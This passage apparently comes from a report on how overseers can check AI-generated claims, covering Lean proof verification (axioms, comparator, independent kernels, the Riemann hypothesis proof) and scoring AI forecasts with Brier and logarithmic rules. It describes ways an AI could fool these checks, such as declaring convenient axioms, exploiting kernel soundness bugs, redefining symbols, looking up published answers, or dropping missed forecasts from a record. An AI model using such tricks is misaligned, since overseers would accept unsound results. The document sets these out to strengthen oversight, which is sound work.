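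If the list left out a finite simple group, the theorem that every such group is on the list would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof can't rule out a definition of the list so loose that it also admits groups that aren't simple, or even every group. A second theorem, showing that every group on the list is finite and simple, would exclude that error. In other fields too, when definitions are too long to read with confidence, an overseer can ask for proofs of several easy facts that should be true if the definitions are right.

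### When the written proof differs from the formal one

An AI system often produces a written proof first and then a Lean version. Using AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language is called autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful translation may provide no evidence about whether the written proof is right.

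Suppose an AI system has to translate a written proof into Lean, and the formal statement of the theorem is correct. The system writes a version, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the proof. This process doesn't check whether the Lean proof uses the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues wrote a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked an OpenAI model to write this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The claim is true and Lean correctly accepted the model's proof, but someone who took that result as confirming the original proof would have accepted a false factorisation.

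Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One step inverts N, a derivative in a fixed direction, and limits how large the result can be. Writing ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m, the paper and the Lean code give these bounds:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Closest Lean theorem: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

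C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of F. The paper adds up terms that shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. In a second example, a bound on pressure, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a bound with different terms.

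None of this casts doubt on the main theorem. The function F has derivatives of every order, so the fifth exists whenever the fourth does, and Lean checked the rest of the proof using the weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof contains an error. They argue that people should still review the written proof even when the Lean proof passes.

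The different mismatches have quite different consequences for an overseer:

| Mismatch | Example | What an accepted Lean proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is false | Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed | Nothing, because no valid proof exists |
| The formal statement is true but weaker than the claim | Goldbach's conjecture with truncated subtraction | Only the weaker statement |
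| The statement matches, but the written proof has an error | The wrongly factorised cubic | The theorem, but not the written proof |
| The statement matches, but the formal proof takes another route | Navier–Stokes | The theorem, but not every step of the written proof |

Whether the last two rows matter depends on why someone wants the proof. Mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere, and a wrong written proof would mislead them. An engineer usually needs only the theorem. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that for software, once the statement is correct, what matters is essentially that a proof exists, though a messy proof may be hard to update when the code changes. Like the engineer, the operator of the data hall can mostly ignore the written proof.

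#### Is faithful translation possible at all?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical text faithfully in every case. Their argument uses a seemingly trivial textbook passage, which lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p. The passage defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

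The identity holds for every number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then n* doesn't exist, so neither does r, and the remark refers to nothing. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate it. To know when to refuse, the translator would have to decide, for any polynomial on the list, whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution.

No program can do that. Even deciding whether one such equation has a solution is as hard as deciding whether any given program halts, the impossible task in Wentworth's counterexample. This follows from the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. The translator faces a harder question, because it must determine whether any of infinitely many equations lacks a solution. When the equations have nine or more unknowns, the translator couldn't always answer even with a device that could tell which programs halt. Bastounis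 and colleagues show that other ambiguities are even harder to resolve, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

Lean doesn't catch the error either. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so the set of n without a solution is empty. Lean would still set n* to 0 and r to 1, and accept the identity.

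This argument rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but it doesn't rule out faithful translation of a particular text. A cautious translator could require a proof that n* exists and refuse the passage without one. It would never make this particular mistake, though it would sometimes refuse passages that make sense. In the terms used earlier for checkers, the theorem limits coverage but needn't increase false acceptance. The Xena post, published a month later, is more optimistic about translation in practice and says that a Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with its informal version easily. The two views are compatible because a single statement is much shorter than a whole paper.

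A better reason for caution is that AI systems have produced bad translations instead of refusing. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project as a milestone, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who criticised the output. One could not find any accurate statements in a book for which Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Another found that the algebraic geometry translation had succeeded only on material already in Mathlib. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. The quotations come from critics and cover only a few books, and newer models may well do better, but the case is a warning against relying entirely on AI to compare the Lean statements with the originals.

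A bad definition in a library can also spread the damage, because later theorems that rely on it may have valid proofs but be about the wrong thing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large formalisation effort but are deeply concerned about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a poor job would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

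### Does the code compile?

Compiling means having Lean process all the code without errors. This takes little effort for a short proof, but AI-written proofs can be huge. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it, but the author's own machine quickly ran out of memory. The code did compile on a machine Anthropic lent, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof before it compiled. The author also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean file can run programs, including one that deletes files.

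Writing such proofs has become much easier relative to checking them. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to roughly 500,000 lines. AI produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem 26 times as long in 11 days. Formal proof used to be too laborious for most engineering work. Langley cites the seL4 project, which proved the correctness of an operating system kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel). Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software.

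Successful compilation is weaker evidence than it looks. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean accepts. The bug was in a low-level function for handling text, not in the kernel's logic. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version in which people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the developers have since fixed it. The compiler's approval alone would not have been enough to establish that result, but the bug doesn't undermine it, because separate programs checked an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code.

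An old proof may also stop compiling even though it is still valid. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version to use. The repairs didn't change any statement. An overseer should therefore store the versions of Lean and Mathlib with the claim, because a valid proof may fail a later check under different versions.

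### Which axioms does the proof use?

Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them. In rough terms, the first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the second lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4. Carneiro (2025) gives the formal versions. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an object from any collection known to be non-empty, without saying how.

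A Lean file can also declare its own axioms. If the AI system declared the axiom "the modelled hall stays below 27 °C", it could prove the theorem in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten parts of a proof. Lean warns about the placeholder when compiling, but the warning is easy to miss in a long log.

Lean's command for printing the axioms behind a theorem reveals both tricks, because Lean counts the placeholder as an axiom, as the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* point out. The command is a strong check on a proof written in good faith. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* is an engineering rule based on this check. It allows only the three standard axioms and no placeholders in the project.

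The axioms that Lean lists for a theorem can change even when the theorem and its proof don't. In Artificial Wasteland's audit, Lean began listing the axiom of choice for eight theorems after an update, because it was now using a different proof of a small fact that they all relied on. Lean's newer command for checking a whole project prints a combined list for everything in the project, including Lean's basic library, so it can't show which axioms a particular theorem needs. An overseer should check the list for the specific theorem and treat an unfamiliar axiom as a reason to look further.

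The list by itself also doesn't stop a hostile file from changing what the theorem means, for example by redefining a familiar symbol. To prevent this, the overseer can give a tool called comparator a trusted file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. Lean's official guide recommends always using comparator if a proof could be malicious. The check is only as reliable as the trusted file. For example, Karazoupis's misleading Goldbach proof passed in an online version of the tool.

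Even the standard axioms and rules are assumptions, though they are among the safest. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if ordinary set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets is too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that the two systems also prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them. For claims of that kind, someone who trusts this version of set theory has no extra reason to distrust Lean's logic. This result does not cover the program that implements the logic.

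### Do independent kernels agree?

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. The proof was invalid, but the file contained no placeholders, and it was accepted by both Lean's official kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel.

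Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the file relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect that part, but a bug elsewhere in Nanoda let through what the file had put there. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the official one. After another researcher reduced the disproof to a short example, Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug would have let a malicious file prove any theorem, even when the overseer used comparator.

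A second kernel makes cheating harder for an author who can search for bugs, because the author needs two bugs that work together. But the two kernels' error rates can't be multiplied in this case, because multiplying them assumes that bad proofs turn up at random. Under that assumption, if two checkers each missed one bad proof in 1,000 and their errors were independent, they would both miss only one in a million. In the Collatz case, the file was built to hit both bugs at once.

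Some second kernels aren't very independent of the official one. The checker lean4lean, for example, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs for others to recheck uses memory, and he compares it to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He blames the size of Lean's kernel, which has built-in rules for complex kinds of definition. Isabelle and its relatives derive these from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction.

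Two days later, de Moura reported evidence that partly answers him. An AI system from OpenAI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, though, so Paulson's observation may still hold for proofs that someone submitted and relied on. His argument for a smaller kernel is also unaffected, since every rule built into a kernel is another place for a bug.

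It isn't clear how likely AI systems are to exploit such bugs on their own. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. But he and others saw a burst of newly found bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. An overseer who wants a check to remain reliable with future models can't assume that those models won't try to exploit bugs.

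#### Kernels that come with a proof

In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would include four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Two are the nanoda and lean4lean checkers involved in the Collatz case. A third, con-leche, is written in Lean and comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, and con-leche is still fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads (parallel streams of work).

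A correct program can still give a wrong answer if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. The fourth kernel, con-ron, guards against this risk. It is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also occur in Rust's.

This is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof. For this to matter, the error would have to go unnoticed, and con-leche would need a real flaw that the faulty proof concealed. Other kernels could also recheck the proof.

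The full command makes six checks, because it also runs the official kernel in two forms. An overseer should count these as closer to three independent checks, because the two official versions and lean4lean share much of their design, and con-ron copies con-leche. That is still a lot of protection, especially since one of them is backed by a formal proof.

#### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis put these checks to work on an unusually large and important claim. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the results on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The main theorem and the four others released with it used only the three standard axioms. By that evening, the kernels had returned these verdicts:

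| Kernel | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 1½ hours after compilation |
| nanoda | Accepted the full proof | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the full proof | Just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all modules, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit | Not stated |
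| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | No verdict | – |

In the last row, the shipped versions of two verified kernels gave no verdict on the proof because they did not yet support one kind of definition in it. A pipeline that recorded every result other than "accepted" as a failure would have wrongly reported that both kernels had rejected the Riemann hypothesis. The final statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities the next day lists both among the checkers that had checked the proof.

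Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that found the proof. Using a related model would be a weakness if readers had to take the results on trust, but they can repeat the checks because the page gives the exact files, their digital fingerprints and the commands. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported proof.

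Rechecking the export doesn't require compiling the 17 million lines again, but the unpacked file is 62 gigabytes. The full set of checks needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, and con-leche alone needs about 50. That is more than a typical laptop has, though a company or a regulator could easily provide it. Checking may become harder as projects grow. De Moura notes that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion, which the present way of exporting proofs can't handle.

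### Checking the controller's theorem

The operator's case needs far less. Suppose the thermal model works in steps of one minute. At minute k, the inlet temperature is T(k) in °C and the servers draw L(k) kW. The fans remove no heat when the temperature is below 25 °C, and 500 kW of heat otherwise. The difference between the heat produced and the heat removed, divided by 400, gives the change in temperature. In Lean, the formal statement could look like this, with `cooling` standing for the rule about the fans:

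```
theorem hall_below_27 (T L : ℕ → ℝ)
    (start : T 0 < 27)
    (load  : ∀ k, L k ≤ 400)
    (model : ∀ k, T (k+1) = T k + (L k - cooling (T k)) / 400) :
    ∀ k, T k < 27
```

The lines labelled `start`, `load` and `model` are assumptions, and the last line is the conclusion. This theorem is simple enough to prove by hand. If the temperature is below 25 °C, a load of at most 400 kW raises it by at most one degree, so it stays below 26 °C. If it is between 25 °C and 27 °C, the fans remove at least 100 kW more than the servers produce, so the temperature falls. Either way, it is below 27 °C a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

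An engineer should write this statement, or at least approve it, before seeing the AI system's proof. The engineer should mainly compare each assumption with the claim in the report. The statement includes the load limit and a condition that the report left out, that the hall starts below 27 °C. The engineer should also check the types of the numbers. The symbol ℝ means that temperatures and loads are real numbers. If the AI system had used natural numbers instead, Lean would calculate 400 − 500 as 0, and the modelled hall would never cool down. The theorem would still be true, and every kernel would accept a valid proof of it, but it would not describe a real hall.

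The engineer should also check that the assumptions can all be true together. If they contradicted each other, any conclusion would follow, including both that the hall stays below 27 °C and that it doesn't. One example that satisfies all three assumptions is enough to rule this out, such as a hall that starts at 20 °C with no load and stays at 20 °C forever.

The remaining checks are routine. The operator compiles the file in a sandbox, uses comparator to check the proof against the approved statement, prints the theorem's axioms and runs the additional kernels. An ordinary computer should be enough for a proof this short, and most of the cost is for the engineer's time.

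If everything passes, the operator knows that in this model the temperature is below 27 °C at every whole minute, for every starting temperature below 27 °C and every pattern of loads up to 400 kW. The operator is still relying on the set theory behind Lean, on at least one kernel having checked this proof correctly, and on the engineer's reading of the statement. The engineer's reading is the most likely of these to be wrong. The operator needs other evidence that the real hall follows the model and that the installed software follows the same rule as `cooling`.

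The theorem also does not cover loads above 400 kW. In this model, the hall would stay below 27 °C at a steady 500 kW, so refusing to run it at 450 kW would be overcautious. But at a steady 520 kW, the fans could not remove heat fast enough. Once the temperature reached 25 °C, it would rise by 0.05 °C a minute and reach 27 °C within 40 minutes. An operator who wants to raise the limit would need to change one number in the statement and ask for a new proof.

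## Scoring predictions of experiments

The one forecast in the revised report on the cooling controller gives a probability of 0.8 that next month's trial will save at least 10%. No proof or document can settle this today. The trial will show whether the saving occurs, but a single result reveals little about whether 0.8 was a sensible probability. An overseer learns more by collecting many forecasts from the same source and scoring them all by a rule chosen in advance.

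### Writing a forecast that can be scored

As it stands, the forecast leaves plenty to argue about. The 10% could refer to fan energy or to all cooling energy, and the comparison could be with the old controller this month or with last January, when the weather was different. If a power cut ends the trial after nine days, one person may count the result and another may not. Unless someone settles these points beforehand, whoever likes the result can pick the reading that suits them. The operator could store an entry like this before the trial starts:

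| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the new controller use at least 10% less fan energy than the old one in this hall from 4 to 31 January 2027? |
| Resolution rule | The controllers run on alternate days, and the fan meter's totals for the 14 days of each decide the answer. If either runs on fewer than 10 days, the question is void. |
| Probability | 0.8 |
| Time stamp | 30 December 2026, 16:00 |
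| Source | The AI system's name and version, and the data it had |

Alternating the controllers spreads the effects of weather and server load fairly evenly between them. The operator also needs to check separately that the fan meter can be trusted. The time stamp helps only if the AI system can't edit the entry later.

Recording an AI system's predictions mainly helps the overseer, who can see how often the system is wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built a research agent that had to write down a numerical prediction before each test and then compare it with the result. In a preregistered comparison, seven of ten versions of the agent's loop did no better than drawing repeated answers from the same model. This result gives little reason to think that writing predictions down makes an AI system a better researcher.

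### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.8 will score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the saving occurs and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose the AI system really thinks the chance is p but states q. Its expected loss is

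p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the system states, and (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. The system therefore does best by stating its real belief. If that belief is 0.8, its expected loss is 0.16 if it states 0.8 and 0.1825 if it exaggerates to 0.95. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some natural-looking scores lack the property. If the operator used the plain gap instead of the squared gap, a system that believed an outcome had a probability of 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.2 for reporting 1. The operator would unintentionally train or select for overconfidence.

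The logarithmic score, the other common proper scoring rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Stated probability | Brier, saving occurs | Brier, no saving | Logarithmic, saving occurs | Logarithmic, no saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

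The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare events. If the chance that the hall overheats is 1 in 100 and the system puts it at 1 in 1,000, its expected Brier loss is less than 1% higher than if it had reported the true chance, while its expected logarithmic loss is about 25% higher. An overseer who cares about rare disasters should probably use the logarithmic score. However, that score gives an infinite loss to a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out wrong, and no number of good forecasts can offset it.

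Neither score works if the system can leave out its misses. Suppose a system gives probability 0.8 to 100 events and only 50 of them happen. Its average Brier loss is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. If it leaves 25 of its 50 misses out of the record, the average falls to 0.24, and the system appears to have some skill. The overseer therefore needs a complete list of forecasts, each recorded when the system makes it.

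Scoring also needs a rule for missing forecasts, because the rule can change which agent ranks first. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict the results of laboratory experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came first on the 44 public tasks that the team could score, but it refused the other 56, which a safety filter had flagged as a biological risk. When the team gave every missing answer the lowest possible score, Opus 5.5 came 12th of 13. Both rankings are correct, so an overseer should report the share of tasks each agent answered alongside its score.

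### Why one result says little

A system that knew nothing about cooling could state 0.8 and score 0.04 by luck. To see how many questions it takes to separate luck from skill, suppose two AI systems forecast the same questions, and one really has a lower average Brier loss by 0.02. This is a meaningful gap, equal to the cost of being off by 14 percentage points on every question. Suppose also that the difference between their losses varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual two-sided 5% test, the overseer needs about

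(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.02)² = 784 resolved questions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An operator who ran one trial a month would wait 65 years, and the AI system would no longer be in use by then. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take only about 32 questions, so very bad forecasters show up fairly soon. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Thirty daily forecasts during one heatwave count as far fewer than 30 independent questions, because the same weather affects them all.

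A score therefore rates a source of claims and doesn't settle whether any single claim is true, but it can help an operator interpret the source's next forecast. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of events given a probability of 0.8 should happen. If only 60 of the system's last 100 forecasts at 0.8 came true, the operator should read the next 0.8 as about 0.6, give or take ten percentage points. This works only if the new question resembles the old ones and the model hasn't changed much.

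A useful forecaster must be well calibrated and must also discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If half of all trials succeed, a system that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator choose which trial to run.

### How well AI systems predict laboratory results

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) tests models on 405 questions about real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The questions come from papers that appeared after March 2025, and the researchers switched off web search so that models couldn't look up the answers. Some questions are multiple choice, some call for a number that must fall within a range set by experts, and some call for a written prediction, which an AI judge grades.

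The 15 models came from six developers:

- OpenAI: o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- Meta: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba: Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B
- DeepSeek: v3

The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts working in their own subfields. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would have earned 10–13% overall, so the weakest models did barely better than chance.

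The experts and the models had similar average accuracy, but the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated as infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated as most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. This difference matters more to an overseer than the similar averages, because ratings that identify the reliable predictions can save some experiments even if most predictions are wrong. However, the experts can have given the top rating to at most a quarter of the questions, since their overall accuracy was about 20%.

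Newer models have since replaced all of those, and they do better than chance on harder material. In November 2026, Tu and colleagues gave agents built on 12 recent models up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access to rank experiments by their results, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. A perfect ranking scored 1 and random rankings averaged 0. The agents averaged between 0.227 and 0.478 on 100 tasks from published papers. In the typical run, they put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The team avoided easy comparisons, such as steadily rising concentrations, and chose most tasks partly for their difficulty, so these scores may understate how well agents would do on ordinary experiments.

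Agents can inflate such results by finding the published paper, so Tu and colleagues added 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. Twelve of the 13 agent set-ups still beat random ranking, but success depended on what the laboratory measured. Every agent ranked one set of battery electrolytes almost perfectly by electrical conductivity, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. When the agents ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they tolerate, scores fell to between −0.55 and 0.07. An average over both tasks would have been a misleading guide to performance on either.

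AI systems also predict machine-learning experiments, which are cheaper to run and closer to their own work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 269 proposed changes would alter a program's score. The best, Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large changes in score. Size matters for the operator's forecast, because a controller that saves 6% reduces energy use but still fails the 10% test.

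Any such score needs a simple baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), another test on machine-learning experiments, compares models' predictions with two naive rules: repeat the last experiment's score, or repeat the best score so far. In the data hall, a naive rule might be that the real saving will equal the simulated one. If the AI system's forecasts are no more accurate than that rule, the operator doesn't need them.

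#### Probabilities from evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (October 2026) tested calibration, which rankings and directions don't measure, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They showed models up to 16 results from related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25.

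OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, they would rate the true one higher about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, mostly because their stated probabilities were too low. They also tended to shift their probabilities further after a new result than the result justified.

This kind of error is easy to fix for anyone with a record of outcomes. Igoe and colleagues found that a simple mathematical rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the miscalibration, though it couldn't improve discrimination. Training a much smaller open model with proper scoring rules improved both calibration and discrimination, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative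 Idea Evaluation*, found something similar on the simpler task of predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A small model that they trained on past results was right 77% of the time, against 61% for the much larger GPT-5. An organisation that stores its forecasts and outcomes is therefore collecting the data it needs to improve its forecasts.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

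There is far more evidence on predictions of public events, such as elections, prices and sports results, than on predictions of experiments. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on yes-or-no questions about the future and compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where a crowd has already estimated the probability.

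In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for up-to-date information. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. This result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, since a test with too few questions would also miss a real difference. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

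Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores are a snapshot from July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. The company normally has them discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and earlier research found that this improves accuracy. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, adds that developers now know the types of data question and can prepare for them. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair, and the institute largely concedes it.

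Its other main objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's current probability, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those figures. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with simply submitting the market probability. Of these, 442 did significantly worse and, after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus also found that the superforecasters had seen the market figures, so the objection doesn't favour either side in the comparison, but it does make a high score weaker evidence of independent judgement.

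The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In a more recent comparison, the forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Together, the two sources suggest that the best AI systems are now about level with the best people on short-term public questions.

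### Does skill on public events carry over?

No one has directly tested whether a system near the top of ForecastBench would also be good at forecasting trials of cooling controllers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats AI forecasters' success on traditional questions as established and says the open problem is how fast it declines on other kinds of questions.

One reason for doubt is that laboratory experiments usually have no prediction market, and there is none for the operator's fans. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on its 100-point index when given the market probability and 51.5 without it. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 50. These baselines are simple and lack the tools of the leading entrants, which might do much better without a market, but the drop shows how much a crowd's probability can help.

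Igoe and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer. They trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities stayed calibrated in the new area, but they no longer separated the hypotheses likely to be true from the rest. The same may well happen when a system moves from forecasting elections to forecasting results in data halls. Events it rates at 0.8 might still happen about 80% of the time, but it could have trouble telling good controllers from bad ones. The large differences between measurements in Tu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that skill may not transfer. An overseer should score the system on the kind of experiment that matters, and initially put little trust in scores from other areas.

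The operator is also asking a conditional question, which is how much energy the hall will use if the operator installs the controller, compared with what it would use otherwise. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, and a new test is under way. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about causes. For example, if operators tend to install new controllers in cool months, energy use will be low after installation whether or not the controllers help.

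Forecasts about AI progress have erred differently, by repeatedly underestimating it. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. AI solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. That forecast has a Brier score of about 0.90, but events with a 5% chance do happen, so this result alone wouldn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. The repeated underestimates are stronger evidence. An operator who relies on AI forecasts about AI-designed equipment should check the forecasting record for a similar bias.

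### When the decision cannot wait

Sometimes the operator must decide before any outcome is available. Four kinds of evidence can help, and each misses something important.

#### Consistency checks

The operator can ask the system related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.8 to a saving of at least 10% and, in a separate conversation, 0.3 to a saving of less than 10%. The true probabilities must add up to 1, so the two forecasts are off by at least 0.1 in total. Likewise, the probability of saving at least 15% can't be higher than the probability of saving at least 10%.

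*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies such checks to tasks whose answers are hard to mark. It found, for example, that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records rose and fell over time, although a record can only improve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit someone could make from it. In the example above, a trader could sell the system two $1 bets, one for $0.80 and one for $0.30, collecting $1.10 and paying out $1 whatever happened. In the paper's tests, forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores.

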